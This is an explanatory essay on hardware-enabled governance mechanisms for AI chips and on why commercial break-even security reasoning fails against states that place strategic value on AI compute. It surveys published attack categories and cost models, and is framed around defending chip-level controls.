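# Why commercial security economics fails when states value AI compute strategically

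## Governed AI chips and who might attack them

A governed AI chip is an AI accelerator, the specialised processor companies use to train and run large AI models, with built-in functions that report, verify or restrict how or where its owner uses it. Policy researchers call each of these functions a hardware-enabled mechanism. The term also covers equipment around the chip, such as network cards, that serves the same purpose. Consumer electronics already contain similar functions. iPhones, for example, have a hardware check that blocks the installation of unauthorised applications.

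Interest in doing something similar for AI comes from how much hardware a leading model needs. A frontier developer might train on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). A few firms, mostly in the United States and allied countries, dominate the supply. A government that wants to limit who trains such models, or wants proof that a rival is keeping to a limit, can therefore start with the chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. But as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), exporters and officials had no reliable way to tell who held a chip after it was exported.

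Hardware security designers usually try to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. A thief will not spend $1,000 to open a box that holds $100. But the people attacking governed AI chips may work for a government, and the amount a government would pay for AI compute may have little to do with the price of the chips.

### What the chip does

Location verification is probably the easiest function to picture. It runs roughly like this:

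1. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key that no other device holds, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.
4. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Several landmarks narrow the region down.

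A slow network only enlarges the circle within which the chip could be, and a regulator can treat a chip that might be in forbidden territory as if it were there. O'Gara and colleagues worry more about replies that come back too fast, for example over rented private fibre. These replies can fool a system that converts delay into distance using typical internet speeds, but not one that relies on the speed of light alone. A more basic attack is to copy the chip's private key into another device, leave that device in the permitted country to answer the server, and use the original chip elsewhere.

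An expiring operating licence works like prepaid electricity. A regulator or manufacturer issues a file that permits a fixed amount of computation. A meter on the chip counts down the allowance, in clock cycles for example, and when it runs out the chip stops or slows drastically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one design in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its performance. Each licence carries a serial number and the identity of one chip, so the owner cannot reuse or share it. The issuer signs the licence with a secret key that it keeps to itself. The chip holds only the matching public key, in memory that nobody should be able to rewrite. An attacker who rewrites it can issue licences at will. An attacker could also get around the limit by slowing the meter or cutting the circuit that throttles the chip.

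A signed report of training is a form of attestation, meaning a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity, state or activity. Meters on each chip record how much computation it did, the chip signs the total with its private key, and an outside verifier checks the signature. By combining the reports from a whole cluster, a developer could show that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computation without handing over the model. However, an owner with a copy of the key could sign any total, and one who tampered with the meter could get the chip to sign a false total without needing the key. The combined total also omits any chip the owner leaves off the list, so the verifier needs a way to learn which chips took part.

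### Key, firmware, enclosure

Each of these functions fails if the secret key leaks, if the chip runs unauthorized firmware (the low-level code that operates the device), or if an attacker can physically access the silicon.

Chips usually protect their firmware with Secure Boot, which allows only code signed by the manufacturer to run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the common way to bypass it. The attacker loads altered firmware, then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the signature. On a chip with no defence against this, the check can pass when it should fail. The chip may then run without a licence, under-count its own work or expose its private key.

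To disturb the voltage, though, an attacker has to reach the circuit, which the enclosure is meant to prevent. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a "flexHEG" design in which the accelerator shares a sealed housing with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Breaching the housing wipes the secrets inside. The key's security therefore depends on the firmware, whose security depends on the enclosure.

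*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which separately checks for current authorisation, so that a physical attacker finds no single point of failure. Ansari doubts that such small blocks (about 40,000 transistors each) have enough room for defences against voltage glitches, or against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as power use.

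Much of the required functionality is already on commercially available chips, as CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) notes, but manufacturers do not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Ordinary chip security mostly protects the user's secrets from outsiders, whereas a governed chip must resist attacks by its own user, who may have possession of it for years.

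### What it means to break one

Tamper resistance is the difficulty of physically altering or reading a protected device. It comes in degrees, which the word "tamper-proof" tends to obscure. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the capabilities and budget to defeat it, and tamper-resistant if some do but others don't. By these definitions, the same enclosure can be tamper-proof when the relevant attackers are all companies but only tamper-resistant when they include a state.

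Tamper response is an automatic reaction to intrusion, such as erasing keys or disabling the chip. A chip that loses its signing key can no longer produce believable reports, but it may still compute. To stop an owner who only wants the compute, the response has to erase a key the chip needs to start, or blow fuses in the chip itself. An electronic response also needs power. O'Gara and colleagues discuss batteries, as well as enclosures whose tiny manufacturing irregularities generate the key, so that drilling a hole ruins the key even when the power is off.

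Tamper-evident features make an intrusion visible to a later inspector. They don't physically prevent the intrusion, and they are of little use if nobody inspects the chip. If a chip destroys its own capabilities when opened, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes it as, in effect, a tamper-evident chip with built-in enforcement.

Cost-to-break is what an attacker must spend to defeat the governance function. It consists of a one-off cost *F* for developing the attack and a cost *c* for each chip, so attacking *N* chips costs *F* + *cN* in total, or *F*/*N* + *c* per chip. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that development costs $200 million and each chip then needs $5,000 of laboratory work. The cost per chip is about $2 million for an attacker who wants 100 chips, but falls to $7,000 for one who wants 100,000.

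A class break is an attack that, once developed, defeats every device of a type at little extra cost per device. In the example, *c* drops to nearly zero and the large buyer pays about $2,000 per chip. Exploiting a firmware flaw or stealing the key that signs everybody's licences can be a class break, but opening enclosures one at a time usually is not.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that how large *N* has to be depends on the attacker's goal. Training a forbidden model takes many compromised chips, but a few are enough to fine-tune or run a model against the rules on a small scale. One may be enough to extract a finished model from the protected system.

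Time-to-break is how long an attacker needs, from the start of the effort, to get usable, ungoverned compute. Delay helps the defender because chips become obsolete. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that a chip generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. An attack that takes longer than that to develop may arrive too late for the chips it targets, unless the next generation shares the flaw.

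### Who attacks, and how openly

Ansari sorts attackers by capability. Commercial actors want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties, and they mostly target logic, exploiting weak firmware checks and licence-validation errors or restructuring workloads to disguise them. Signed firmware and a properly enforced boot process prevent much of this, at least in principle. Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions can also attack selected chips physically, using methods such as voltage glitches and side-channel measurements. States have semiconductor failure-analysis laboratories, where engineers can remove a chip's packaging, probe the bare silicon, rewire circuits with a focused ion beam or reverse-engineer the entire design.

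Even so, Ansari thinks the laboratory attacks do not scale, because editing thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible even for a state. Ansari considers it a more serious danger that a state could plant a back door at the design, packaging or foundry stage, which would then spread through a whole production run. Ansari concludes that protection should make circumvention more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and ensure that attacks by states leave traces.

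The argument depends heavily on the claim that attacks are economically implausible at scale, which is a judgement given without a cost estimate. Whether an attack is economically implausible depends on how much the state wants the compute. A state could also use its laboratory once to find a flaw that it can then exploit on every chip.

CNAS instead classifies attackers by how much they mind being discovered. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very large sums and do not care who finds out. These settings don't correspond to Ansari's tiers, since a state laboratory can work in secret or openly, though working in secret is much harder.

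Take a state that wants to train a forbidden model on 50,000 governed chips without anyone noticing. Defeating the mechanism is only part of the work. The chips have to go on answering location checks from where they are supposed to be. The computation they report has to fit the electricity that the building draws. Every enclosure has to look untouched on the day an inspector picks it out, and one badly resealed box can give away the rest. Large numbers work against the attacker too. If testers examine one in every thousand new chips at random, the chance that a batch of *n* compromised chips puts at least one in the sample is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which Aarne and Petrie work out as 63% for a batch of 1,000. (This assumes that the testers recognise a compromised chip when they have one on the bench, which is a lot to assume.)

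Owners who do not care about being discovered can skip all of that. They can ruin a few hundred chips while they learn, saw the enclosures open and ignore every later location check, as long as the chips they keep still work. Petrie and Aarne therefore ask for tamper evidence to discourage covert attackers and permanent disablement of the accelerator to discourage overt ones. Tamper evidence is easier to build than permanent disablement. CNAS considers it a feasible next step that may be sufficient where occasional inspections are possible, with full tamper-proofing to follow in later generations of chips.

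### Two political situations

A state may attack chips that it imported under another state's export rules, which it never agreed to. The exporting side controls the design and has strong influence over manufacturing, which makes it harder for the importing state to plant a back door at the source, but the exporting side loses physical access on delivery. Inspectors may not be welcome, and a smuggled chip has no declared address where they could inspect it. If the importing state is caught, it would most obviously lose future deliveries, and if those have already stopped, it has less reason to hide the attack. Location checks and operating licences are the natural tools here, and members of the US Congress have proposed location checks for exported chips in the Chip Security Act.

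A state may also attack its own chips when they are governed by an agreement it has signed. In that case, the attacker owns the buildings, employs the guards and may have made some of the hardware. Aarne and Petrie write that it could corrupt the manufacturing process, divert chips to a secret data centre, or tamper with them inside a declared one. If the parties cannot trust a common design, Aarne and Petrie suggest nested enclosures, with rival blocs each designing and producing their own. The signed reports matter most here, but they are further from ready than location checks. Ansari rates software-based location checks as near-term, while on-chip metering still needs research and development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that when the same chip both runs the workload and verifies it, tighter security can mean delaying or replacing the whole commercial product.

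A signatory, by contrast, has presumably accepted inspections, so somebody will look for evidence of cheating. It also gains most from cheating while the other parties still comply, which gives it a reason to stay covert. Ansari therefore compares the right standard to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a state has misused its own nuclear material. But a signatory has this reason for secrecy only while it wants to stay in the agreement. If it decides to leave, it can begin attacking openly overnight, with the chips already in its data centers. Petrie and Aarne want the chips to have a built-in means of disablement for this case, because otherwise a promise about future use lasts only until the state that made it opens the hardware.

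The ordinary advice in either situation is to raise the cost-to-break until an attack costs more than it is worth to the attacker. Defenders can estimate that point for a company. For a state, the estimate must also include strategic value, which is what the state would pay for compute beyond its market value because of the military or political advantage it expects. Strategic value has no obvious ceiling, so it is unclear whether any finite cost-to-break would be enough against a state and, if not, how much detection, attribution (establishing who carried out an attack, to a standard that supports a response) and punishment would have to add.

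## The commercial break-even rule and where it fails

The advice to make an attack cost more than it earns comes from people who wanted to put a price on security. Around 2000, software buyers had no good way to tell secure products from insecure ones, and sellers competed by adding security features, some of them barely tested. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring a system's security by the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Cryptographers already judged ciphers by the cost of cracking them with the cheapest equipment and best known methods. The comparison between a $1,000 barrier and a $100 prize comes from this paper, which applied it to an adversary who wants money.

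A company can measure the cost of breaking its system by offering a reward for each new vulnerability and fixing what testers report until the reports stop. Anyone who could still break the system for less than the reward would presumably have collected it, so the reward becomes a lower bound on the cost to break. The security company RSA, for example, offered up to $200,000 for breaking the keys of its cryptosystem. But the method can't establish a bound higher than the reward, and nobody is going to offer $3 billion to find out whether a chip would survive a $3 billion attack. It also relies on capable attackers preferring the reward to using the exploit, and a state laboratory has no such preference.

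Schechter's $1,000 example also holds only if the attacker cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts, according to a footnote. Schechter and Smith built a model around that exception in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*. Their thief finds one flaw in a widely used product and robs the organisations that run it. An organisation is not safe just because breaking in would cost more than the thief would gain there, since the thief adds up the gains from all of them.

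A security flaw that a thief can use on one victim after another is worth the thief's expected profit from one theft divided by the chance that each theft exposes the flaw. If a theft brings in $1 million on average, after allowing for failures and fines, and has a 10% chance of revealing how the thief got in, the flaw is worth $10 million. If defenders double the chance of exposure to 20%, its value falls to $5 million, because the manufacturer will issue a patch sooner, ending the thefts.

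A patch does little against thieves who automate the attack and hit everybody at once. They stop adding targets only when the extra loot no longer justifies the extra risk of losing everything. If all targets hold the same loot, the best number to attack is about 50 when each one adds a percentage point of risk, and about 500 when each adds a tenth of a point. Schechter and Smith point out that the added risk is tiny when every target relies on the same packaged defence, as a fleet of identical chips does.

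Patching is even less effective when the attacker owns the devices. Unlike a bank that learns of a flaw, a state that has just unlocked its own chips will not install the fix. The manufacturer can protect only the chips it has not yet sold and those whose owners still accept updates.

Schechter and Smith assume that thieves avoid attacks on which they expect to lose money. They exclude competitors, who benefit from the victim's losses, and terrorists, who value damage for its own sake and may think they have less to lose if caught. A state that attacks governed chips is more like these attackers than like a thief. It can rationally accept a financial loss because it attacks for reasons other than money.

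### The break-even formula

Take an owner with *N* governed chips. Breaking the governance function on a chip unlocks compute with a market value of *v*. As before, *F* is the one-off cost of developing the attack and *c* is the further cost for each chip. The attack pays when

*Nv* > *F* + *cN*

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. An unlocked chip earns $2 an hour and runs 70% of the time for three years, so *v* is about $36,800. The owner has 100,000 chips. Developing the attack costs $3 billion, and unlocking each chip costs another $10,000. The attack therefore costs $4.0 billion and earns $3.68 billion. A firm would lose $320 million, so it would not attack.

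The firm's decision is close, however. The attack becomes profitable if *c* falls below *v* − *F*/*N*, or $6,800 per chip. A slightly larger owner, with about 112,000 chips, would profit even at the original $10,000, because the development cost would be spread over more chips. Whether a chip is secure therefore depends partly on how many its owner has.

A state adds the strategic value *S* to the left side:

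*Nv* + *S* > *F* + *cN*

If *S* is $20 billion, the state gains $23.68 billion from an attack that costs $4.0 billion. The threshold for *c* becomes *v* + (*S* − *F*)/*N*, which is about $207,000, or thirty times the cost that stops the firm. If *c* is $10,000 per chip, any *S* above $320 million is enough to change the decision, and that is less than a tenth of the market value of the compute.

A class break, which takes *c* to roughly zero, makes the attack worthwhile even for the firm.

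| Attacker | Cost per chip | Total gain | Total cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | $10,000 | $3.68bn | $4.0bn | Abstains |
| Firm with a class break | $0 | $3.68bn | $3.0bn | Attacks |
| State, *S* = $20bn | $10,000 | $23.68bn | $4.0bn | Attacks |
| State, *S* = $20bn | $207,000 | $23.68bn | $23.7bn | Abstains |

So far we have assumed the attacker knows that the attack will work. In practice, it has to spend most of *F* before it finds out, and it spends *c* on each chip in the fleet only if development succeeds. If the probability of success is *p*, the condition becomes *p*(*Nv* + *S* − *cN*) > *F*. In the example, at $10,000 per chip, the state should go ahead if it believes its chance of success is above 13%, so a research programme that will probably fail can still be worth funding. The firm should not go ahead even if success is certain.

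Leaders may not decide by expected value. Arquilla and Davis (1993), in *Modeling Decisionmaking of Potential Proliferators as Part of Developing Counterproliferation Strategies*, modelled national leaders considering weapons of mass destruction as weighing the most likely, best and worst outcomes of each option. For AI, the best outcome might be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The worst might be that a rival gains that advantage first. A leader who gives these extremes a lot of weight could approve an attack with a negative expected value. A leader who dreads being caught could also reject an attack with a positive expected value.

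### What the defender will pay for

Somebody has to pay for a barrier of $207,000 per chip. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives the standard model of how much a firm should spend on protection. The model starts from the loss a breach would cause, the probability of an attack, and the vulnerability, which is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more. Extra spending lowers the vulnerability, but each dollar helps less than the one before, and no finite sum reduces it to zero. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar saves just one dollar of expected loss.

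In one of their numerical cases, the expected loss is $400,000 if the firm does nothing and every attack succeeds. The best investment is $100,000, a quarter of that. Half of all attacks still succeed at this level of spending, because preventing more of them would cost the firm more than it would save. This is sensible for a company that can absorb an occasional breach, but poor guidance for an agreement that a single breach could ruin.

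Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad families of assumptions about how spending reduces vulnerability, the best investment never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. People often quote the figure as a general ceiling, which Gordon and Loeb did not claim to have proved. Jan Willemson directly challenged it at a 2006 workshop (Shostack + Friends, *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do*, 2006).

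A more serious problem for governed chips is that the model has no strategic attacker. Gordon and Loeb hold the probability of attack fixed, so the firm's spending makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not deter anyone from trying, which is the purpose of the break-even rule. They also explicitly exclude national assets and catastrophic losses, because it is unrealistic in those cases to assume that a firm weighs only average losses. The 37% figure therefore does not help determine how much protection a governed chip should have.

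The model also assumes that the firm paying for protection suffers the loss. Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), argued that security often fails because this is untrue. His example was fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security than the European banks but had much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

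A chip manufacturer is in something like the European banks' position. It pays for the enclosure and sensors and accepts lower performance, while the damage from a compromised chip falls mostly on governments. Anderson and Moore describe a related conflict between a machine's owner and its designer, which a governed chip also has. Fines, liability or purchase contracts could give the manufacturer more reason to prevent that damage. Without them, a manufacturer that strictly follows Gordon and Loeb will count only its own losses and spend far less on security than a government would want.

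Anderson also thought that attackers had statistics on their side, because an attacker can use any bug, while the defender has to find that particular one. He imagined a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing on average to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian, who defends the British Army's computers, has 10 million hours. Anderson says that Brian finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. The inputs actually give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which strengthens his argument.

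In Anderson's example, Paddy attacks part-time and needs to find only one bug, while Brian, the defender, has far more resources but must find them all. A state attacker would have Brian's resources and Paddy's easier task, so the defender of a large, complex chip would be at an even greater disadvantage. Anderson suggested making the security-critical part small enough for testers to find all its bugs, but he doubted that software companies would accept the inconvenience. This approach is more promising for governed chips, because a separate security processor can be far simpler than the accelerator it monitors. It helps against logical flaws but not against physical attacks such as drilling through the chip's lid.

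Governments' own incentives can also discourage them from reporting flaws. Anderson described an American agency that discovers a flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping quiet would let the agency spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese, and its officials would get credit for the results. An exporting government that finds a flaw in a governed chip might face the same choice if the flaw also lets it look inside a rival's data centres.

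### How laboratories score an attack on a smartcard

Smartcards are probably the commercial product most similar to a governed chip, because the card has to keep secrets from the person holding it. The reasoning behind their security is openly commercial. In *Attacking smartcards*, a set of lecture slides for security students, Poll asks whether the attacker's effort is greater than the possible gain, and divides attackers into hobbyists who want fame and professionals who want money.

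Testing laboratories measure the effort side of this comparison with a points system in which harder attacks score higher. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), draft guidance from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the scoring. Evaluators give an attack points for the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the design and number of samples it requires. They also consider whether the attacker used specially prepared samples with known secrets.

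The evaluators score each attack twice. "Identification" covers working out the attack and demonstrating it once. "Exploitation" covers repeating it on another card, using instructions from the first attempt. These correspond roughly to *F* and *c*, although the evaluators add the two scores without multiplying either by the number of cards. If the first attempt reveals a master key that every card shares, which is a class break, the evaluators generally give no points for exploitation because the next attacker already has the key.

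The guidance assumes that the first attacker passes everything on to the next one. ENISA calls this a worst case, since rival criminal gangs might not share. A state programme would normally work this way, with one laboratory writing the instructions and a few hundred technicians following them.

The time scale shows that the designers had an attacker with limited time in mind. An attack that takes less than an hour to work out gets no points for time, and one that takes more than a month gets five. Evaluators can award six for more than four months if they have measurements to support the estimate. The only higher rating is "not practical", so a five-month attack and a two-year attack can get the same score. Testing a new chip from scratch should take about three person-months. A certificate therefore reflects how the chip held up against a small, expert team for about three months, plus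 some extrapolation, while a state could assign a hundred such teams.

Powerful attacks are not necessarily costly, either. The French evaluation laboratory CESTI LETI gave this as one reason for a separate smartcard table. A sister scheme, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), covers equipment in protective enclosures and rates the attacker's "window of opportunity". For the owner of a governed chip, that window can last the chip's whole working life.

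Anderson also complained that, for certificates of this kind, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, rather than the people who rely on the result. For governed chips, a government relies on the result and could insist on commissioning its own tests. Even then, the laboratory would deliver a score for effort, which someone would have to convert into dollars and compare with *S*.

### Does any finite cost suffice?

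In principle, a high enough finite cost can stop a state. For any finite *S*, there is a cost per chip at which the attack becomes a loss, and in the example it is $207,000. A state also cannot spend more than it can raise, however much it wants the compute.

A cheaper alternative lowers the limit further. Suppose the state in the example could get equally good compute, equally soon, for $10 billion by smuggling in ungoverned chips or building its own. It would then refuse to pay more than $10 billion to break the governed chips, even though it values the result at $23.68 billion. A cost of $70,000 per chip would be enough to deter the attack.

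The attacker would still get the compute by another route, so protection above $70,000 per chip achieves nothing in this case until the defender closes that route. Closing it raises the threshold back towards $207,000. The other route may also get cheaper with time. Ansari argues that chip governance is feasible only while a few companies and countries dominate manufacturing, and that this window is narrowing.

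As advice to an engineer, though, the claim that no finite cost suffices is closer to the truth than the algebra suggests, because the engineer has to choose a target without knowing *S*. States don't publish the figure and may not have calculated it. A state would also have good reason to seem uninterested in AI compute if that led its rival to build less secure chips.

*S* can also jump after the engineer has finished. If a crisis raised it from $20 billion to $60 billion, the threshold in the example would rise from $207,000 to about $607,000 per chip, with the chips already deployed in the other state's buildings. Replacing them is slow. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip governance mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. So a defender who wants protection in a crisis has to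 build for the highest *S* it thinks plausible over the life of the chips, and pay for it even in years when *S* is low.

The defender pays to protect every chip, whereas the attacker pays only for the chips it attacks. If manufacturers sell 5 million governed chips and spend $1,000 protecting each, they spend $5 billion. An attacker with 100,000 chips pays to break only a fiftieth as many. The defender therefore spends more than it adds to the attacker's costs unless each dollar of protection adds at least $50 to the cost of breaking a chip. To raise that cost from $10,000 to $207,000 with $1,000 of protection, each dollar would have to add $197.

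Cryptography gives the defender a large advantage, because a slightly longer key adds almost no work for the defender but makes guessing it enormously harder. Physical protection probably gives a much smaller one. A better sensor or a tougher enclosure presents the attacker with a new engineering problem, but a laboratory that solves it can train people to repeat the solution.

All of these calculations also assume that the attacker has to work on chips one at a time. A class break, such as a leaked signing key, removes the whole per-chip barrier, whether the defender spent $5 billion or $50 billion on enclosures. Intelligence agencies have looked for such shortcuts for decades. With *c* at zero, *F* alone would have to exceed $23.68 billion to stop the state in the example.

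Schechter and Smith recommend varying targets that would otherwise be identical. Suppose manufacturers divided the 100,000 chips among eight designs with nothing in common, and each design needed its own $3 billion attack. Unlocking all the chips would cost $24 billion, even with a class break for every design, and the state would not attack. Real designs would share components, tools and engineers, so a discovery about one would often help the state attack the next. The state could also try to acquire chips of only one or two designs. And the defender would have to develop and test eight designs, which most manufacturers would find hard to justify. Still, giving each chip its own keys and varying the design between batches would address the class break directly, unlike thicker enclosures.

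### When money can buy time

A defender that cannot make an attack unprofitable may still be able to slow it down. How well this works depends on which parts of the attack a richer attacker can speed up.

An attacker can easily speed up repetitive work by adding workstations. If one workstation takes a day to open a chip, 100 workstations need 1,000 days to open 100,000 chips, and 1,000 workstations need 100 days. The attacker can also buy more microscopes and more samples to destroy, hire more staff, and try several approaches at once instead of waiting for the first to fail.

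Steps that depend on each other are harder to speed up with money. Suppose developing an attack takes 18 months of work that must be done in sequence, plus ten team-years of work that can be divided. One team would need eleven and a half years, ten teams would need two and a half, and a hundred teams would need about 19 months. Adding more teams could never bring the total below 18 months. These numbers are invented too, and a real programme would lose time to coordination. Money also does not quickly produce experienced people if only a few exist. And a state that wants to stay covert cannot recruit a thousand specialists or buy rare equipment in bulk without somebody noticing.

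Companies will pay a lot to avoid delay, but only up to a limit. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its total value. The company would presumably pay up to about that amount to avoid the delay. For a state in a race, a year could be worth most of *S* if the advantage goes to whoever trains a certain model first. Such a state would pay far more than a company to go faster, and would lose far more from any delay that money could not remove.

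Secrets that expire can create a delay of this kind. ENISA gives the example of a smartcard system in which every card has its own keys and the operator deactivates a lost card within days. An attack that takes a week to extract the keys is then impractical, whatever the attacker's budget. If the card contains keys for the whole system, even an attack that takes a year can succeed. The same reasoning would favour short-lived keys and frequently renewed licences on governed chips. Short-lived keys protect the reports and licences that depend on them, but they don't help if the attacker cuts out the circuit that slows the chip down, because the chip then no longer needs a licence.

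Defences also weaken over time. Poll warns that ten-year-old smartcards may be easy to break today, as tools improve and researchers publish new attacks. *F* is therefore an estimate for a particular date. This weakening matters less for governed chips, which soon become obsolete for frontier training.

### Falling costs and the window that controls buy

In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the RAND research organisation, models what this kind of delay is worth to a government. Actors in the model weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. Once a frontier developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more and more actors find it worth acquiring.

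The government or alliance running the controls will tolerate access by some actors but not others. As costs fall, the gap between how many actors want the capability and how many it will accept widens, and enforcement becomes more burdensome. Controls can therefore weaken even if policy stays the same. The burden may eventually exceed what the regime can sustain, although Sytsma does not treat this as inevitable. In Sytsma's model, a regime fails only if three conditions are all met, and governments can influence two of them.

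Export controls and similar tools raise the cost of acquisition, which deters actors who were only just willing to pay. But the underlying cost continues to fall, so they become willing again later. If the cost of reproducing a capability halved every year, a control that doubled the cost would delay them by one year, and a control that quadrupled it would delay them by two. A five-year delay would require multiplying the cost by 32. Sytsma recommends extending the delay with enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors to monitor rises.

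For governed chips, falling costs would mean a smaller *N*. If better algorithms halved the number of chips needed for a given model, the attack in the example would cost $3.5 billion instead of $4.0 billion. The state's $20 billion of strategic value would also be spread over half as many chips, so the cost per chip needed to stop the attack would rise from $207,000 to about $377,000. A barrier high enough for the first model could be too low a few years later, even if nobody found a flaw in it.

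This applies most directly to actors for whom the compute is worth about as much as the attack costs, such as companies, smaller states and criminal groups. If a state already values the compute at several times the cost of the attack, doubling that cost may not delay its decision at all. The increase may still delay the result if it comes from added steps that the state cannot speed up.

The model also concerns capabilities that someone has already demonstrated. A state that wants to be first may care little that last year's capability is getting cheaper, because the strategic value comes from having what its rivals lack. Frontier training runs can grow even while the cost of matching an old one falls. A two-year delay could matter a great deal to that state, or not at all if its rivals also make no progress in that time.

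Sytsma would use the time to develop safeguards further downstream, especially around the scarce inputs needed to turn an AI capability into a particular harm. These inputs may remain governable after the models no longer are. The plan is more promising against a small group, which might lack laboratory equipment or materials, than against a government that already has laboratories, factories and armed forces.

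## How much states appear to value frontier AI compute

The $20 billion of strategic value in the last section's example was invented. A real estimate has to come from either arguments about what a state could gain from compute or evidence of what governments say, spend and sell. The arguments can justify tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Governments' actions up to late 2026 are harder to interpret, but most suggest a lower figure.

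### The case for a very high value

High estimates usually start from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead large enough to make world domination possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain how AI could produce such a lead, although they argue against racing. In this argument, whoever controls artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task, can automate most labour. Large numbers of these systems then speed up science and industry, and the resulting economic and technological lead becomes a military one.

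*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the holder can also keep its position indefinitely. A permanent lead would be much more valuable than a temporary one, because it would settle every later dispute as well as giving the leader whatever it could achieve before rivals would otherwise have caught up.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays on AI reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, is among the most confident about AI's military value. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his claims that a lead of only months could be decisive and that the military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents.

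Months could matter this much only if AI progress became far faster than it is now. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how that might happen. AI systems take over more of AI research, which in effect enlarges the research workforce. The larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. But each new advance tends to take more work than the last, because researchers find the easy improvements first.

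Economists compare the two effects with a number *r*, the returns to research effort. If AI already does all the research, an *r* below 1 means the growing difficulty outweighs the other effect and progress fades. Progress continues at a steady rate if *r* is exactly 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. Once two rivals were both moving at that speed, a six-month gap between them would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

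AI systems that do research run on chips, so a state with more chips would have more researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at roughly today's running costs, a single frontier developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands.

The evidence for this is thin, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The estimates of *r* rest on limited data, some research may resist automation, and a training run can take three months or more regardless of the researchers' ability. Compute might also limit progress. If experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier models grow, the available data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion.

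A compute bottleneck would make a sudden runaway lead less likely, but it would also make chips the scarce input that everybody needs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI systems can maintain without growth in human labour or training compute. If there is a threshold at which acceleration becomes self-sustaining, extra chips are probably worth most to a state just short of it.

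### Small probabilities and enormous stakes

A government does not have to believe most of this to pay a lot for compute. It only has to multiply. The strategic value of a batch of chips is roughly

*S* = Δ*w* × *q* × *D*

Here Δ*w* is how much the chips raise the state's chance of finishing first, *q* is the chance that finishing first brings a decisive advantage, and *D* is what the state would pay to hold that advantage rather than let a rival hold it.

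Suppose 100,000 unlocked chips raise a state's chance of finishing first by 2 percentage points. Its leader thinks the winner has a 10% chance of getting a decisive advantage, and values that advantage at $10 trillion, about a third of annual US economic output. To the leader, the chips are then worth 0.02 × 0.10 × $10 trillion, or $20 billion, on top of their market value. If the leader put the chance of a decisive advantage at only 1%, the chips would still be worth an extra $2 billion.

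In the last section's example, any strategic value above $320 million made the attack worthwhile. With these stakes, *q* would need to be only 0.16%, or about one in 600. A leader could therefore approve the attack even while thinking that Aschenbrenner is almost certainly wrong.

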